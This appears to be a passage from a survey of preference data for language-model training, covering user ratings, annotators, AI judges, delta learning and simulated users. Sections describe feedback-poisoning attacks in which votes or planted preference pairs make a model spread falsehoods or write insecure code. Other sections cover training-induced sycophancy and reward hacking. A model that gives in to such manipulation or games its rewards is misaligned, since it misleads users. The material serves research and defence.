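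A rating rate therefore means little without its denominator, and the best-known figure has lost its original one. Many texts repeat that 1 to 3 per cent of users give ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) credits the figure to a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, apparently *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). *DRIFT* proposes a way to train on users' complaints and does not measure how often people rate. The only source it cites at that point is a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the site of Nebuly, a company that sells software for learning from the users of language-model products. *DRIFT* appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, so later authors could cite a peer-reviewed paper for a figure that came from a vendor.

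Nebuly has since given a lower figure. AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), a description of a February 2025 talk, puts the share of users who click a thumb at less than 1 per cent. The tianpan.co blog post *Human Feedback Latency* (2026) calls the older figure a "1-3% response rate", which a reader could easily take as the share of responses rated rather than the share of users who rate. These shares can differ greatly. If 2 per cent of users rate one response in twenty and everyone else rates none, users rate 0.1 per cent of responses, assuming that raters and others use the assistant equally often. The Nebuly figure is thus compatible with Meta's, but it should not be treated as a measurement.

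People also give feedback in words, by telling the assistant what was wrong. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. Broader definitions of feedback produce much higher counts.

| Service | Kind of feedback | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Love reaction | About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages |
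| Cider Chat | Thumbs up or down | About 0.6% of turns |
| Cider Chat | Thumbs up or down | About 2% of conversations |
| ChatGPT | Comments typed in the chat | Just under 4% of conversations |
| Unspecified products (Nebuly, 2024) | Ratings of any kind | 1–3% of users |
| Unspecified products (Nebuly, 2025) | Thumbs up or down | Less than 1% of users |

### What a low rate costs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an assistant earns more hearts than the old one. The usual method is an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one version or the other and compares the two rates. If the old version earns hearts on a share $p_1$ of messages and the new one on a share $p_2$, the number of messages needed in each arm is approximately

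$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which wrongly finds a difference in one test out of twenty when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

For a 10 per cent relative rise from Meta's rate, $p_1$ is 0.001 and $p_2$ is 0.0011, so $n$ is about 1.6 million messages per arm. If users rated 2 per cent of messages, about 80,000 per arm would be enough to detect the same relative rise. In both cases the old version collects about 1,600 ratings during the test. The required number of ratings hardly depends on the rate, so a signal that is twenty times rarer needs about twenty times the traffic. Detecting a smaller relative rise of 1 per cent from Meta's rate would take about 158 million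 messages per arm.

These figures are minimums because the formula treats messages as independent. Twenty hearts from one enthusiastic user give the developer less information than one heart from each of twenty users.

Han and colleagues tested versions of Meta's chatbot on at least 1 million prompts each, and one version raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 per cent. With exactly 1 million messages per version and a starting rate of 0.1 per cent, a test would detect a true rise of that size only about 56 per cent of the time. Meta may have used more messages, but a company with a thousandth of its traffic could not have run the experiment.

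### How little a rating says

If the tenant reacts to the letter with a heart, the developer can't tell whether she liked the tone, the legal argument or the speed of the reply. Love reactions are especially ambiguous. Han and colleagues found that they cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users treat the chatbot as a companion, and that people often leave one to end a chat in a friendly way.

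Written comments could explain a rating, but fewer people write them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. 76.0 per cent said they had ever clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and 29.0 per cent said they had ever added a comment. About a quarter of those who had commented did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT, while over half of those who had clicked a thumb did so that often.

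The comments that users do leave tend to be vague. Sharma and colleagues quote examples such as "wrong" and "The flow is not natural". The second identifies a problem, but a developer can't tell from it which sentence to change or what a natural version would look like. Several of the people they interviewed had trouble putting what they meant into words. One knew what they wanted but couldn't get it across to the model, and another found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong.

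Users also click the wrong rating by mistake. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Feature Request*, a ChatGPT user complains of hitting the wrong thumb about five times and guesses that at least 5 per cent of their ratings are mistakes. One person's guess is weak evidence, but small error rates matter when one kind of rating is rare. Suppose users like 90 per cent of the responses they rate and misclick 5 per cent of the time. Then 14 per cent of the ratings are thumbs-down, and almost a third of those are mistakes. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that users could not change a rating after submitting it, so the tenant who later found the inventory would have been unable to withdraw her thumbs-up for the furious letter.

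### Why people don't rate

Once the tenant has a usable letter, she copies it into an email and leaves. To rate it, she would have to stop halfway through her task. Nam and colleagues attribute the low feedback rate at Google to this lack of motivation to interrupt work. Interviews by Sharma and colleagues suggest that users don't often rate failed conversations either. They spoke to 16 people for half an hour each, 11 of them experienced users of assistants for complex tasks. When a conversation went wrong, these users typically repeated the request, opened a new chat, tried another company's model or finished the task themselves. One gave up on correcting the assistant if it got basic things wrong more than twice.

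Users also get no direct benefit from rating a response. A thumbs-down doesn't fix that response, and any improvement comes months later and reaches all users, whether or not they gave ratings. People usually don't learn what became of their feedback either. Of the 152 respondents in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments, only 11.2 per cent had received any follow-up from OpenAI. The company did offer a reward when it launched ChatGPT, giving $500 in API credits to winners of a competition that ran until the end of December 2022. Asking for ratings more often is less attractive, since Chang, Gomez and colleagues cite earlier evidence that frequent requests can make users less satisfied.

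Some people don't know that they can rate responses. In the same survey, 78 respondents had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, and the most common reason, given by 34.6 per cent of them, was that they had not noticed the features. Four of the five inexperienced users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed also didn't know they could give feedback.

The most stubborn obstacle is that users often can't judge the answers they are asked to rate, because they turn to an assistant for what they don't know. A tenant who asks for help writing a letter about her deposit probably can't tell whether it misstates the law, and looking up each claim would take longer than asking did. One of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees described reviewing answers by "a gut check" of the overall structure, and another held back from giving feedback because they were still learning from the response. Some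 evidence comes only later, such as when the landlord's lawyer replies. Nam and colleagues warn that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer he doesn't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. A more convenient feedback button would collect more ratings from such users but wouldn't help them judge the answers.

Better design can still help with the other obstacles. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, an interface with six aids for giving feedback, and had 20 people complete one set of tasks with it and with ordinary ChatGPT. The participants gave more and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. But they were volunteers working on tasks the researchers had arranged, so the experiment can't show whether people would make the same effort during their own work.

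### Who rates

A small sample would be less of a problem if it were random. Pollsters can describe a country by asking a few thousand people because they try to choose whom they ask, but chatbot users decide for themselves whether to leave a rating.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, notes that users may be more inclined to give a thumbs rating to a response that was notably helpful or notably bad, so both extremes may be over-represented. It therefore cautions against comparing rates in the thumbs data with rates in ordinary traffic, but treats trends within the data as informative. These trends are reliable only if the kinds of users who give ratings, and the kinds of responses they rate, stay roughly the same. A redesigned button or an influx of new users could change the share of thumbs-up without any change in the model.

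There is little direct evidence about which users rate responses. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, people who used ChatGPT daily were more likely to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written a comment. Both associations were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the respondents, 63 per cent were men, more than three quarters were under 35, and a fifth had worked in AI or a related field.

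This is hard to compare with the general public. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of research on ChatGPT's consumer traffic, reports that women may now outnumber men among ChatGPT's users. But the survey dates from a time when about one American adult in seven had tried ChatGPT, and its organisers recruited on AI forums and screened paid participants for whether they had given feedback. They say the sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor those who rate its responses. The difference may therefore reflect how the audience has changed, or where the organisers recruited.

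There is better evidence that selection also affects which conversations get ratings. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that practical guidance made up 29 per cent of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 and programming 4.2 per cent. Hearts on Meta's chatbot, by contrast, cluster in emotional and personal conversations. A developer who relied on hearts would learn much more about companionship than about practical tasks such as spreadsheet work.

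The bias can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose version A satisfies 80 per cent of users, and one satisfied user in a thousand leaves a heart. Version B satisfies 70 per cent, but its cheerful sign-offs lead two satisfied users in a thousand to leave one. Per million messages, A gets 800 hearts and B gets 1,400. In an A/B test with enough traffic, B would win with high statistical confidence.

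### Trolls and poisoned feedback

Some people rate with no intention of helping. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". A milder form of adversarial feedback comes from users who want the model to break its rules. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in two large collections of conversations. In examples they read, users congratulated the model for answering requests it should have refused. At Meta, people seldom left a heart on a refusal, even an appropriate one, so a reward model trained on hearts sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering out such data helped only marginally, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate reward for safety instead.

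*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single attacker with an ordinary user's access could change what a model tells everyone else, using just prompts and votes. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the attacker writes a prompt that sometimes produces the desired falsehood, then upvotes the responses that contain it and downvotes the harmless ones. When the developer trains on those votes, the falsehood becomes more likely in other people's conversations too. Hillel and colleagues used the method to plant invented facts and false financial news and to make a model write less secure code. The experiments show that preference tuning, often thought to affect mainly style and manners, can also change what a model presents as fact.

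Earlier work assumed an attacker who could insert examples into the preference data itself. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), these examples favoured responses that praised or criticised a chosen target, such as a company. A reward model trained on this data passed the preference on to the policy over several rounds, in which the policy wrote multiple responses and learned from the highest-scoring one. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such attacks, reports that corrupting 5 per cent of the preference data was enough to have a significant effect. Negative opinions were harder to plant than positive ones. The poisoned reward models still did well on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only those scores would have had trouble noticing the attack.

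An attacker would need a great many votes to supply five per cent of all ratings on a popular service, but far fewer to dominate the ratings on an obscure subject, because honest users supply almost none. If a little-known company comes up in 1,000 responses and users rate one response in a thousand, the developer will get about one honest rating. Twenty malicious votes would then make up 95 per cent of the ratings about that company. Developers can make this harder by limiting how much any account counts, or by checking factual claims before training on them. But these measures may also discard unusual ratings from honest people who know a rare subject well.

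### Why outsiders can't get the data

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed users because they could not get access to the feedback that people had submitted through ChatGPT. Nam and colleagues analysed Google's logs from inside the company but could not share them. Han and colleagues published a graph comparing their reward model's predictions with actual rates of Love reactions, but removed the numbers. Companies have an obvious reason to keep this data secret, since ratings would show competitors where a product is weak and could help them train their own models.

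Privacy concerns restrict access even when a company wants to share its feedback data. A thumbs-up is useless for training without the conversation it rates, and the tenant's conversation may contain her name, her address and her side of a legal dispute. Data-protection laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limit what a company may do with personal data, and publishing it for any researcher to download is much harder to justify than using it internally.

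Some users are also missing from the data because they don't consent to its use. OpenAI's sample of about 1.8 million ChatGPT conversations, assembled for statistics on how people use it, excluded users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave an age under 18, and all deleted chats. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would ask users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their conversations. It would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years, and the change did not apply to its business services. People who refuse are unlikely to be a random group, since a lawyer or a patient has more reason to refuse than someone asking for a recipe.

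Rating a response can affect how long a company keeps the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to study changes over time because Anthropic stored it for longer than ordinary chats. The older conversations that remain are therefore disproportionately ones that users chose to rate.

Business use is the largest gap in what companies publish. OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT at work for September 2026 cover only individual plans and exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding product. The company acknowledges that the figures probably under-represent business and technical uses. People using ChatGPT for these purposes often have the expertise to judge a response.

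### Public conversations and arena votes

Researchers outside the companies rely heavily on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for permission to record and share what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and say which is better.

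Arena voting avoids several of the problems above. Voting doesn't interrupt visitors, because they came to compare models. Each vote compares two answers to the same prompt, which is the form of data that reward models and DPO need. Unlike InstructGPT's annotators, the voters judge answers to requests they wrote themselves.

However, these requests may not reflect a real need. Liu, Zhang and Choi describe the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as shorter than those in WildChat, with more edge cases and poorly defined tasks. Someone who invents a riddle to see which model fails doesn't need to use the answer, and can reward the more impressive one without finding out whether it would have worked. Praise also means different things in the two collections. The prompts that drew praise in WildChat were of higher quality than average, which suggests satisfied users with demanding tasks. In LMSYS-Chat-1M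 they were of lower quality, and many came from people trying to get around a model's safety rules.

WildChat is closer to everyday use, but its users also selected themselves. They agreed to let strangers read their conversations in exchange for free access, so the collection probably includes few conversations from people who had confidential problems or already paid for an assistant. It also has no votes like the arena's, so researchers have to infer from a user's next message whether the user was satisfied.

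Both collections go out of date quickly, because a 2023 complaint about an arithmetic error is little evidence about a model that no longer makes that error. Liu, Zhang and Choi report that logs are unavailable for newer models, so they studied complaints about older models' answers and had a stronger model write improved versions.

Researchers can also collect their own data, but not at a comparable scale. Chang, Gomez and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to question language models and judge the answers. The workers completed 1,336 tasks, and 27 people did 80 per cent of them.

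### When volume makes up for a low rate

For the largest companies, the number of ratings is hardly a problem. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so if users rated 0.1 per cent of them, that would produce 2.5 million ratings daily. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. At the same rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages, which ChatGPT handles in roughly an hour.

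Such data can be useful as well as plentiful. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI took responses that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, added comparisons from annotators, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than its predecessor. The flags helped because each one identified a particular failure that OpenAI could have someone check, without having to assume that the flags were representative.

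A large volume of ratings doesn't remove the bias from self-selection, however, and the volume varies widely between subjects and languages. If people rated programming answers as often as any others, the 4.2 per cent of messages about programming would still yield over 100,000 ratings a day, but most subjects and languages are far smaller. If an assistant received 50,000 messages a day in one language, users would rate about 50 of them across all subjects. Testing for a 10 per cent improvement in that language would take all of its traffic for more than two months, and questions about tenancy law might get one rating a week. A start-up whose chatbot answers 10,000 messages a day would need about eleven months for the same test, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

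## What developers use in place of user feedback

A start-up that can't wait eleven months for its users' ratings can pay people to judge which responses are better, have another language model do so, or extract preferences from text that people wrote for other purposes. All three methods produce the labels needed for reward models and DPO, but the judgement no longer comes from the person who made the request.

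### Paid annotators

An annotator reads someone else's request and decides which response is better under the developer's guidelines. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes these guidelines as intricate documents that set priorities and cover unusual cases. Annotators often mark their choice on a scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". An eight-step scale has no midpoint, so annotators can't mark a tie. Before training, developers commonly reduce the answers to a preference for A or B, which discards how strong the preference was.

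Many developers buy this work from a specialised vendor. In a typical contract, the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The developer uses the first batches to refine the guidelines and usually discards more of their data than it does from later batches. Comparisons help most when they concern responses from the model in training or a closely related one, so data that arrives late may be of little use. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000 and thinks developers have probably spent millions on data that never contributed to a final model.

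The price of a single comparison depends heavily on which expenses are included. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, used an earlier estimate of three minutes per judgement and a wage of $15 an hour, which comes to $0.75 for the annotator's time alone. If a $500,000 contract delivered 50,000 usable comparisons, each would cost $10.

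Researchers often report how well annotators agree as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators checked whether a response broke a specified rule. Pairs of annotators agreed in 88.9 per cent of cases, for a kappa of 0.76.

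Raters agree less when the question leaves more to interpretation. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts labelled how models responded when users disagreed with them. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on whether the model explicitly apologised, but 0.54 on what happened to its original claim. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students scored responses on a five-point scale. They gave the same score 56 per cent of the time, but were within one point of each other 95 per cent of the time.

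Detailed guidelines raise agreement among annotators by defining what counts as a good answer, so the labels arguably reflect the views of whoever wrote the guidelines more than those of any user. If the guidelines favour short answers, a hundred annotators may agree that the shorter of two letters to a landlord is better, even though the tenant wanted every detail included. InstructGPT's tendency to hedge seems to have come from its guidelines. Asking annotators to imagine the user helps only partly. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers about code from the viewpoint of a described user whose needs differed from their own. They said the work was difficult, and several admitted to skimming long answers and relying on rules of thumb.

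A comparison of three datasets suggests that the choice of judges and instructions can matter a lot. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined requests in which the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In votes on Chatbot Arena, the response that agreed more with the user won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to study differences in values, the more agreeable response lost slightly more often than it won, by 2.3 points. Each group judged different responses, so these differences can't be attributed entirely to the instructions.

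Guidelines can require annotators to do work that users rarely do. A developer can pay an annotator to look up the law on deposits before choosing a letter, while the tenant will probably go by how the letter sounds. The annotator's label may then be closer than the tenant's own thumbs-up to what she would endorse once informed. At $15 an hour, however, twenty minutes of research raises the price of a comparison from $0.75 to $5.75. The annotator also can't look up whether the tenant still has her inventory or dreads a quarrel with her landlord. Annotators can therefore improve on users' judgement when quality depends on public facts, but they know less than the user when it depends on her private circumstances.

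Inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, Lambert also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses. The writer knows what they meant, but a second person may be less inclined to reward a response for agreeing with the writer. Separating the two roles is hardly practical in a conversation of several turns, because the conversation has to continue from the chosen response.

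### AI judges

An AI judge receives the request, one or more responses and a set of criteria, then picks a winner or scores each response. To build preference pairs, a developer typically collects responses from several models, has the judge score them, and pairs a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. Saito and colleagues paid about $0.05 for each judgement by GPT-4 in 2023. At their prices, labelling 125,000 pairs would cost $6,250 with GPT-4 and $93,750 with people.

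Judges can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. For open-ended chat, the developers of Olmo 3 had Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score each response between 0 and 1. About 29 per cent of the prompts used in reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's instruction-following version were general chat, and 18,761 of them came from users of WildChat. The judge, rather than those users, scored the responses.

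On narrow questions, judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators, and 0.76 between annotators. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, kappa on what became of a model's claim was 0.52 between the judge and the experts, and 0.54 between the two experts. A judge can also match people on broader preferences. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students compared personalised responses, and the judge agreed with their majority in 90.14 per cent of cases.

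Other tests of overall quality have been less favourable. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 pairs equally good. The judge agreed with them on 41 of the other 57 (72 per cent). A preference dataset without ties would have required them to pick a winner in every pair, so about 40 per cent of its labels would have recorded a preference the annotators didn't have.

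Agreement between the judge and human raters also varies with the task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the judge's scores correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.575 for image generation, but only 0.171 for outreach and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. The raters were members of the researchers' laboratory, scoring work that participants had produced with AI models. The participants' own ratings of the models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance, so neither the judge nor the raters are a reliable substitute for users' opinions here.

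Averaging human scores can make a judge look better than it is. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that its judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. However, it compared people with each other individually, but compared the judge with the average of three people's scores, which partly evens out individual quirks. Even with this advantage, the judge's correlation with people was lower for how helpful an answer was (0.423) than for how technical it was (0.557).

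### The biases of judges

The best-known bias of language-model judges is a preference for longer responses. Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs from HH-RLHF and compared its choices with those of the crowdworkers. GPT-4 usually agreed when the crowdworkers had chosen the longer response, but it tended to pick the longer one even when they had chosen the shorter. It exaggerated a preference for length that people in that dataset already had. The experiment is old, but *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) still lists length among the superficial features that sway judges, along with formatting and how closely a response resembles the judge's own writing.

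Developers now often correct for length during training. Rufus-Air's penalty for long responses is one example. Another is a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so that a long response can't get a large implied reward just by having more tokens.

Some judges also favour whichever response comes first or second. Developers can detect this by asking twice with the order reversed, and can treat a changed verdict as a tie. To guard against a model's preference for its own writing, they can use a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the responses. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions from a Claude model for this reason. The judge was still too generous, with a false positive rate of 43 per cent. Adding a sentence that told it to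 be conservative raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48, but the experts' kappa with each other was 0.724.

Overly generous judges distort ratings more than comparisons, because a judge that overrates two responses equally can still choose the better one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on single responses and found that their scores clustered near the top of the scale. Two of the judges gave average ratings between 7 and 8 out of 10 to responses that had lost a comparison. The scores also changed with the random seed, and when scores are this close together, that variation makes it hard to tell a good response from a mediocre one.

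Writing a judge's criteria gives a person the same influence as writing annotation guidelines. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria and, separately, on criteria that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the 20 values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.88 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.93 per cent for the models trained on the opposite values.

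The gap is small but has the same sign for all 20 values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can cause the problem, but not how often they do in practice.

### Delta learning

Delta learning, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, produces preference pairs without a judge. A developer has a large and a small model from the same family answer every prompt, and labels the large model's response as preferred. The preferred responses need not be better than what the model being trained can already write, because DPO trains it on the difference within each pair. Instella-MoE's 150,000 pairs were labeled this way.

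Olmo 3 combines delta learning with judging. In 125,000 of its preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, wrote the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 open models. Another 10,000 pairs are longer conversations. *Olmo 3* reports that combining the two main kinds of data gave larger gains than either alone.

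Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that this stage had the side effect of making models more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. They took 1,000 factual questions that the models answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that an expert disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer in 12 per cent of cases after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. Later reinforcement learning left the rate roughly unchanged. DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone produced a rate of 35 per cent, while the judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase seen with the full dataset.

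Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the two models that wrote the pairs. Under the same kind of challenge, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. The mathematics of preference training shows why such a ratio matters. Let $p_C$ be the probability that the large model writes a given response and $p_R$ the probability that the small one does. If we see two responses and know only that each model wrote one of them, the probability that $y_1$ came from the large model, and is therefore labelled as preferred, is

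$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. Training on these labels rewards a response for being more typical of the large model than of the small one, whether or not that makes it better. Suppose the large model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time and the small one 45 per cent. Correctness then receives a reward of about $\log 2$, or 0.69, while giving in to pressure, at a ratio of 22.5, receives about 3.1.

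To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' rates. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6 per cent. Plain SFT on the large model's responses raised the rate much less than DPO did, while KTO and five other methods that use both good and bad examples raised it at least as much as DPO.

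The formula does not explain why the large model gives in when a user challenges a correct answer, because the training pairs contain almost no such conversations. Only 11 examples involved a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model giving in. When just one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6 per cent of the time. The tendency must therefore have come from differences in text that looked harmless. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not reduce it. Training on about 75,000 random delta-learning pairs was enough to produce the full effect, so deleting suspicious examples is unlikely to be a practical remedy.

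Judged pairs are less prone to this problem because the preferred response doesn't always come from the same model. Tülu 3 is an older open model whose developers used only judged pairs. DPO slightly reduced how often it gave in, but retraining it on delta-learning pairs more than doubled the rate. Judging doesn't fully remove the problem, since judges tend to choose responses from larger models, which often give in more. Blank and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice facts, so the size of the effect for other model sizes and tasks is unknown.

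Delta learning can transfer harmless habits too, at the expense of useful ones. Curci and colleagues consider a stylistic feature that appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label with an accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If a large model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and a small one in 30 per cent, it is possible to pick out the large model's answer by bullet points alone with 75 per cent accuracy. More data from the same two models doesn't lower that accuracy. The model being trained can then reduce its loss by learning to write bullet points instead of better answers, which is a form of reward hacking.

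The results fit this account. Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on an existing set of judged responses from many models, and its average score on four tests rose by 4.80 points. When they used the same prompts but took responses from fixed pairs of models, the average fell by 0.14. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of data work about equally well. The conflict may partly reflect the choice of models, since Curci and colleagues trained older models with at most 8 billion parameters. For most of the models they tested, using responses from more than two models made up some of the difference, even without a judge. Developers who don't want to pay for judgements can therefore at least vary which models write the responses.

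### Simulated users

A language model can also play the user, typing requests and then rating the conversation. Developers do this mainly to test agents, which have to deal with a customer over several turns. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, using the same agent throughout. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of how closely its behaviour and ratings matched those of people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

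| Feature of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's work easier. They volunteered details that people left out, such as order numbers, and seldom lost patience. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations more favourably than the people who took part, especially on how human the agent seemed, but it slightly underestimated how often the agent completed the task. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some features improved but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

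The choice of simulator can also change a result. On τ-bench's shopping tasks, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. They also compared simulators with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing.

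Even the people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were, in a sense, substitutes for real users. They were told which flight to book and didn't have to live with the result. A customer about to miss a wedding may behave less like the simulators than these participants did.

### Preferences in existing text

People have also written billions of words of advice, reviews and answers without any thought of training a model. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, turn such text into preference pairs with a method they call PUGC. Suppose a former tenant has posted an account of how she got her deposit back. PUGC processes it as follows:

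1. A language model writes a question that the post could answer, such as "How do I get my landlord to return my deposit?"
2. The same model checks that the post contains enough information to answer the question, and otherwise discards the pair.
3. The policy writes several answers without seeing the post.
4. A judge scores each answer with the post as a reference.
5. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

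The method therefore measures how well an answer matches what a writer chose to share. It needs no human labels but still relies on a judge model. Showing the post to the small judge that Tan and colleagues used raised its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, by an average of 8.45 percentage points on 202 pairs of answers. People might have chosen differently from GPT-4 Turbo, though.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO and 60,000 reference texts reached a length-corrected win rate of 35.93 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. The same model reached 26.56 per cent after training on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an established preference dataset, with the same judge but no reference texts. For a less polished starting model, the gain was only 2 points. Tan and colleagues also found that more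 text helped considerably, while its quality mattered little. The method helped little with mathematics, programming and summarising, probably because the texts contained few suitable examples and the judge was weak in these areas.

In an older technique, preference-model pre-training, a reward model trains on millions of pairs of texts from public websites before it learns from a small set of commissioned comparisons. The pairs include Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments, for which readers' votes indicate the better text, and Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. In experiments with models of up to 52 billion parameters, this pre-training reduced the number of commissioned comparisons that large reward models needed. Models with fewer than about a billion parameters gained little when they had only 500 commissioned pairs.

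The reward models did better when they first learned to tell good texts from bad ones than when they first learned the websites' rankings. With 500 commissioned pairs, the difference was about 5 percentage points. This is probably because a ranking learned from forum votes can conflict with the one a developer wants, and the model then has to unlearn it. For example, an answer about recovering a deposit may have won votes because readers enjoyed its story about a dreadful landlord, even though few of them needed the advice.

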